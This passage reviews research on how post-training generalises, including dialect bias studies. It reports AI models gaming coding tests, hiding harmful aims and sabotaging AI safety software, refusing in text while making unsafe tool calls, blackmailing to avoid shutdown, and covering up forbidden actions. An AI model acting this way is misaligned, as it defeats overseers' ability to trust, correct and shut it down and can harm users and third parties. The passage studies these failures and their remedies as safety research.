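The clearest gain from RL itself is in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was 13.0 points at 128 attempts and 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might narrow it further, although the RL model had little room left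 to improve.

RL may also add more when a model can use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information. They tested it on questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts per question, the RL model solved 81 of 100 questions and the base model solved 77. The RL model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, each model solved three questions that the other missed.

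RL in these small models mostly makes existing solutions more reliable, and it adds more when the task is unfamiliar or a few examples supply the missing step. Current systems can improve further because developers can combine RL with better pretraining and distillation. A finished model can therefore go well beyond its original base model even if each round of RL adds little that is new. Developers also train for far longer than most of these experiments did. Lambert reports in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that the RL run for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, took nearly four weeks on 220 processors.

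## Safety training that held in chat and failed in agent tasks

A model rewarded for writing correct programs can learn to cheat, because the grader is usually a set of automatic tests, and a program can pass them without solving the problem, for example by stopping early and reporting success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learned such tricks also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests. RLHF then corrected its behaviour in conversation, but not in agent tasks, where a model uses tools and takes a series of actions.

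### From cheating on tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid and colleagues started from a pretrained model and taught it how to cheat on coding tests, through either extra training documents or the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because their tests could be cheated. Automatic tests supplied the reward, so this stage was not preference training.

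The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to misbehave much more often in other ways, which nobody had trained or told it to do. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. When it worked as a coding agent on software for AI safety research, it tried to weaken that software in 12% of attempts.

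The researchers suggest that pretraining text links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more likely to misbehave in those other ways. In the earlier Anthropic experiment, documents about reward hacking had only small effects on their own, whereas here the model also earned rewards for cheating.

The researchers next applied RLHF with standard, chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

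Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied prompts in RLHF, and inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting reduced the final misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

These rates don't measure how often released models misbehave, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. The experiment does show that RLHF can fix a model's behaviour in one setting without fixing it in another.

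### Why good conduct in chat leaves so much open

The first section gave the training objective for a single prompt. Developers average it over all the training prompts, so two models that respond identically to those prompts get the same value, even if they behave differently on other prompts. If the training prompts are all conversations, a model that never sabotages anyone's work scores the same as one that refrains only in conversation. Which model training produces depends on the starting model and on how changes to the shared weights affect responses to other prompts.

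The Bayesian reading of preference training gives a rough picture of why varied prompts help. Suppose both dispositions are equally likely at first, and both lead to good conduct in 99% of conversations. A thousand well-behaved conversations then leave the odds at 1:1. Now add ten agent tasks, in which the general disposition leads to good conduct 99% of the time and the narrow one 50% of the time. Good conduct in all ten shifts the odds by a factor of $(0.99/0.5)^{10}$, or about 900, towards the general disposition. (The numbers are invented, and real training does not literally weigh hypotheses in this way.)

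Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt allows cheating, is consistent with this explanation. If the prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, a model that cheats is acting against its developers' wishes, and the reward strengthens any disposition to do so. If the prompt allows cheating, a model that simply follows instructions will cheat too, so the reward does much less to strengthen dispositions that would also lead to sabotage.

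### Refusing in text and acting through tools

MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately created a misbehaving model, but ordinary chat models also behave differently when they have tools. For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each had a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Short programs checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or skipping a required approval.

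The table covers the version with tools and no added pressure. The last three columns give the share of requests that a model had refused in chat but that still led to an unsafe tool call:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, overall | Unsafe call, neutral instructions | Unsafe call, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
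| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The overall figure also includes instructions that encouraged the model to use tools. Command R's rates were low partly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The tool versions of a request named specific tools, so their wording differed from the chat versions, and some of the gap may come from that difference. Gupta and colleagues also didn't test the models before post-training, so their results show that refusal transfers poorly but not which stage of training is responsible.

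They looked for a cause in the refusal direction, which Du and colleagues had compared in Llama before and after post-training. In four of the five models, hidden states carried a weaker signal along this direction when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. But weakened refusal explains only part of the problem. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool rather than by leading it to a safer call.

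A model can refuse a request in its text and carry it out through a tool call in the same response. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found such cases in all six models they tested. 219 such cases remained when the prompt included safety instructions.

But training on text can change tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot of supervised fine-tuning on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful tool calls became rarer and harmless ones continued. Other models did worse, and two stopped using the tool for harmless requests as well. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence about any particular model.

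### Open and hidden bias about dialect

Even when no tools are involved, training can also leave a gap between a model's stated views of a group and its judgements of people. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared what models stated about African Americans with how they judged people who wrote in African American English (AAE), which linguists recognise as a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

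Matched-guise probing adapts an experiment in which people hear the same message in two accents and describe the speakers. The model reads a text in AAE or its equivalent in Standard American English (SAE). One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers put each text into a prompt that doesn't mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and record the probability the model assigns to various adjectives as the next word.

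For an adjective $t$ and $n$ pairs of prompts, $a_i$ in AAE and $s_i$ in SAE, the association score is

$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid a_i)}{p(t\mid s_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. If "lazy" were always twice as likely after the AAE text, its score would be $\log 2\approx 0.69$.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of African American English (AAE), they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The researchers also gave models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Across the models they tested, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English (SAE). In first-degree murder cases where the models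 had to choose between life imprisonment and death, they chose death 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

One study examined the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and rating each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rating rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for questions that named African Americans. For texts in African American English (AAE), it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training.

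In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of preference-based fine-tuning by training Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used DPO and two other algorithms, one of which relied on a reward model. After DPO, the association scores of personality traits were 0.175 higher on average, which means that the probability of a trait after African American English (AAE), relative to its probability after Standard American English (SAE), had risen by about 19%. But the pattern across traits hardly changed, and the model still associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAE and neutral ones with SAE.

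The results changed little with three passes through the data instead of one, with two other preference datasets, or with a Mistral model. GPT-3.5 was also used to translate about 75,000 of the training examples into AAE, in case the model had been trained on too little of the dialect. This shifted the scores somewhat further towards AAE but did not change the overall pattern. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, the average change was only 0.053, which suggests that the supervised fine-tuning had made the associations harder to alter.

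Open bias changed more than hidden bias, but when the prompt named race, the traits each model most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average. An earlier version of *Aligning to What?* concluded that training had mostly either worsened both kinds of bias or left them relatively unchanged. The 2025 version better supports the conclusion that hidden bias was relatively unchanged than that it worsened. The models were small, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so fuller training might have had a larger effect.

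The reward gap is a likely explanation. Preference data about harmlessness includes many openly racist answers to reject, but it rarely includes two answers that differ only in how they judge a speaker of African American English, so the reward does little to change that judgement. The reward model may even reinforce the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English.

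Post-training may also make hidden bias worse by changing how a model interprets a prompt. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before post-training and 8.1% after. When asked to assign "black" and "white" to such words itself, it gave "black" to the negative ones 64.1% of the time before and 91.4% after, where an even split would be 50%.

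When the researchers replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate in the post-trained model was only 38.5%. Tests on the hidden states of the smaller 8B model suggested that post-training had made it more likely to read "black" as a colour. Copying in hidden states from a prompt that was clearly about race reduced the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Sun and colleagues propose that the model becomes cautious only when it registers that race is involved. But if the model reads the words as colours, part of the 91.4% may reflect ordinary associations with black rather than racial bias.

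### Newer models and dialect

Later models still show the pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. The texts differed only in a person's name in one experiment and only in dialect in the other.

All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. But all 19 rated the writer of an AAE text as less hireable than the writer of the SAE version, by an average of 30.5 points. They were also 77.4 points less likely to call the AAE text professional, and 16 of the 19 rated its writer as less intelligent.

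Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check. Anyone can swap names in a job application and compare the results, but few people test dialect. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test base models for comparison. Its dialect test also used only 35 pairs of texts, and some of the gap in "professional" ratings may reflect how formal the texts sound. Formality explains the lower intelligence ratings less easily.

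The size of the bias also depends on how the question is asked. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets in both dialects on 12 traits. The bias was larger when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference between the dialects was about 52% larger on average.

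Naming the dialect made the bias worse in these comparisons for two of the three models. Hofmann and colleagues found that models are more positive when race is explicit, but they named a racial group without showing any dialect. Here the model saw the tweet and the dialect label together, so the two results may not conflict.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the dialect bias directly. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B to give an AAE tweet the scores it had given the SAE version, but this did not reliably remove the bias. When the model rated tweets one at a time, as in training, the difference in scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. The results were no more consistent when the model compared tweets side by side.

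### Training on advice, principles and stories

The strongest evidence that safety training can carry over comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models had shown a similar failure, sometimes resorting to blackmail or other serious misconduct in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause and compared remedies.

The researchers concluded that the misconduct came mainly from a gap in what the safety training covered, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. Most of the safety training was RLHF on ordinary conversations without tools, which had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat. In an agent task, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more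 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

An obvious remedy is to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers generated about 10,000 in which the model had the opportunity to misbehave but didn't, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. They then tried examples in which the model also reasoned about its values, and conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. These are the average rates of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of test dilemma:

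| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data gave the same result as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although the advice data was much less like the test. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

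The quality of the advice mattered more than its topic. Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then rewriting it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no fine-tuning.

None of the results in the table came from preference training. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to choose which dilemma examples to keep, but this worked even worse than the simple check for good conduct. They think the preference model could not recognise good behaviour in an agent task either. RLHF with that preference model might therefore have failed even if its prompts had included such tasks.

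The researchers also tried a remedy before chat training. They continued pretraining a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This stage trained the model to predict text, without a grader or comparisons between answers. With a large set of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate after a little ordinary fine-tuning fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described difficult conversations.

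The benefits of the documents lasted when the researchers applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to a smaller model. They also made this training more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to ordinary chat requests. Misconduct in the test dilemmas then fell slightly faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Of the remedies in the study, this is the closest to preference training, and it resembles the more varied RLHF that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

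### How far the remedies carry over

The documents can change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles and then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models came to hold different values. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with more than one set of principles, and the documents influenced which set each model followed in new situations.

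OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained a model on the documents about badly behaved AI systems that Tice and colleagues had written for their pretraining experiment. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning taught it to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved systems scored much the same as those trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

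The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments used different models, documents and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents described one assistant's character in detail and explained why it behaved as it did, which may matter more than general examples of good AI behaviour. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of document in the same model.

Fixes for specific faults can also carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop post-training methods for ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents were free to choose their training methods, so this is evidence about post-training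 in general rather than preference training. Each problem had public benchmarks for measuring progress, which is not true of every kind of misconduct.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more sceptical, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and those models never resorted to misconduct in the test dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that such a score would not rule out harmful actions in situations their tests did not cover.

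Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since misbehaved in practice, including by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes finding the causes of such incidents and monitoring models' hidden states for misconduct that does not appear in their written reasoning.
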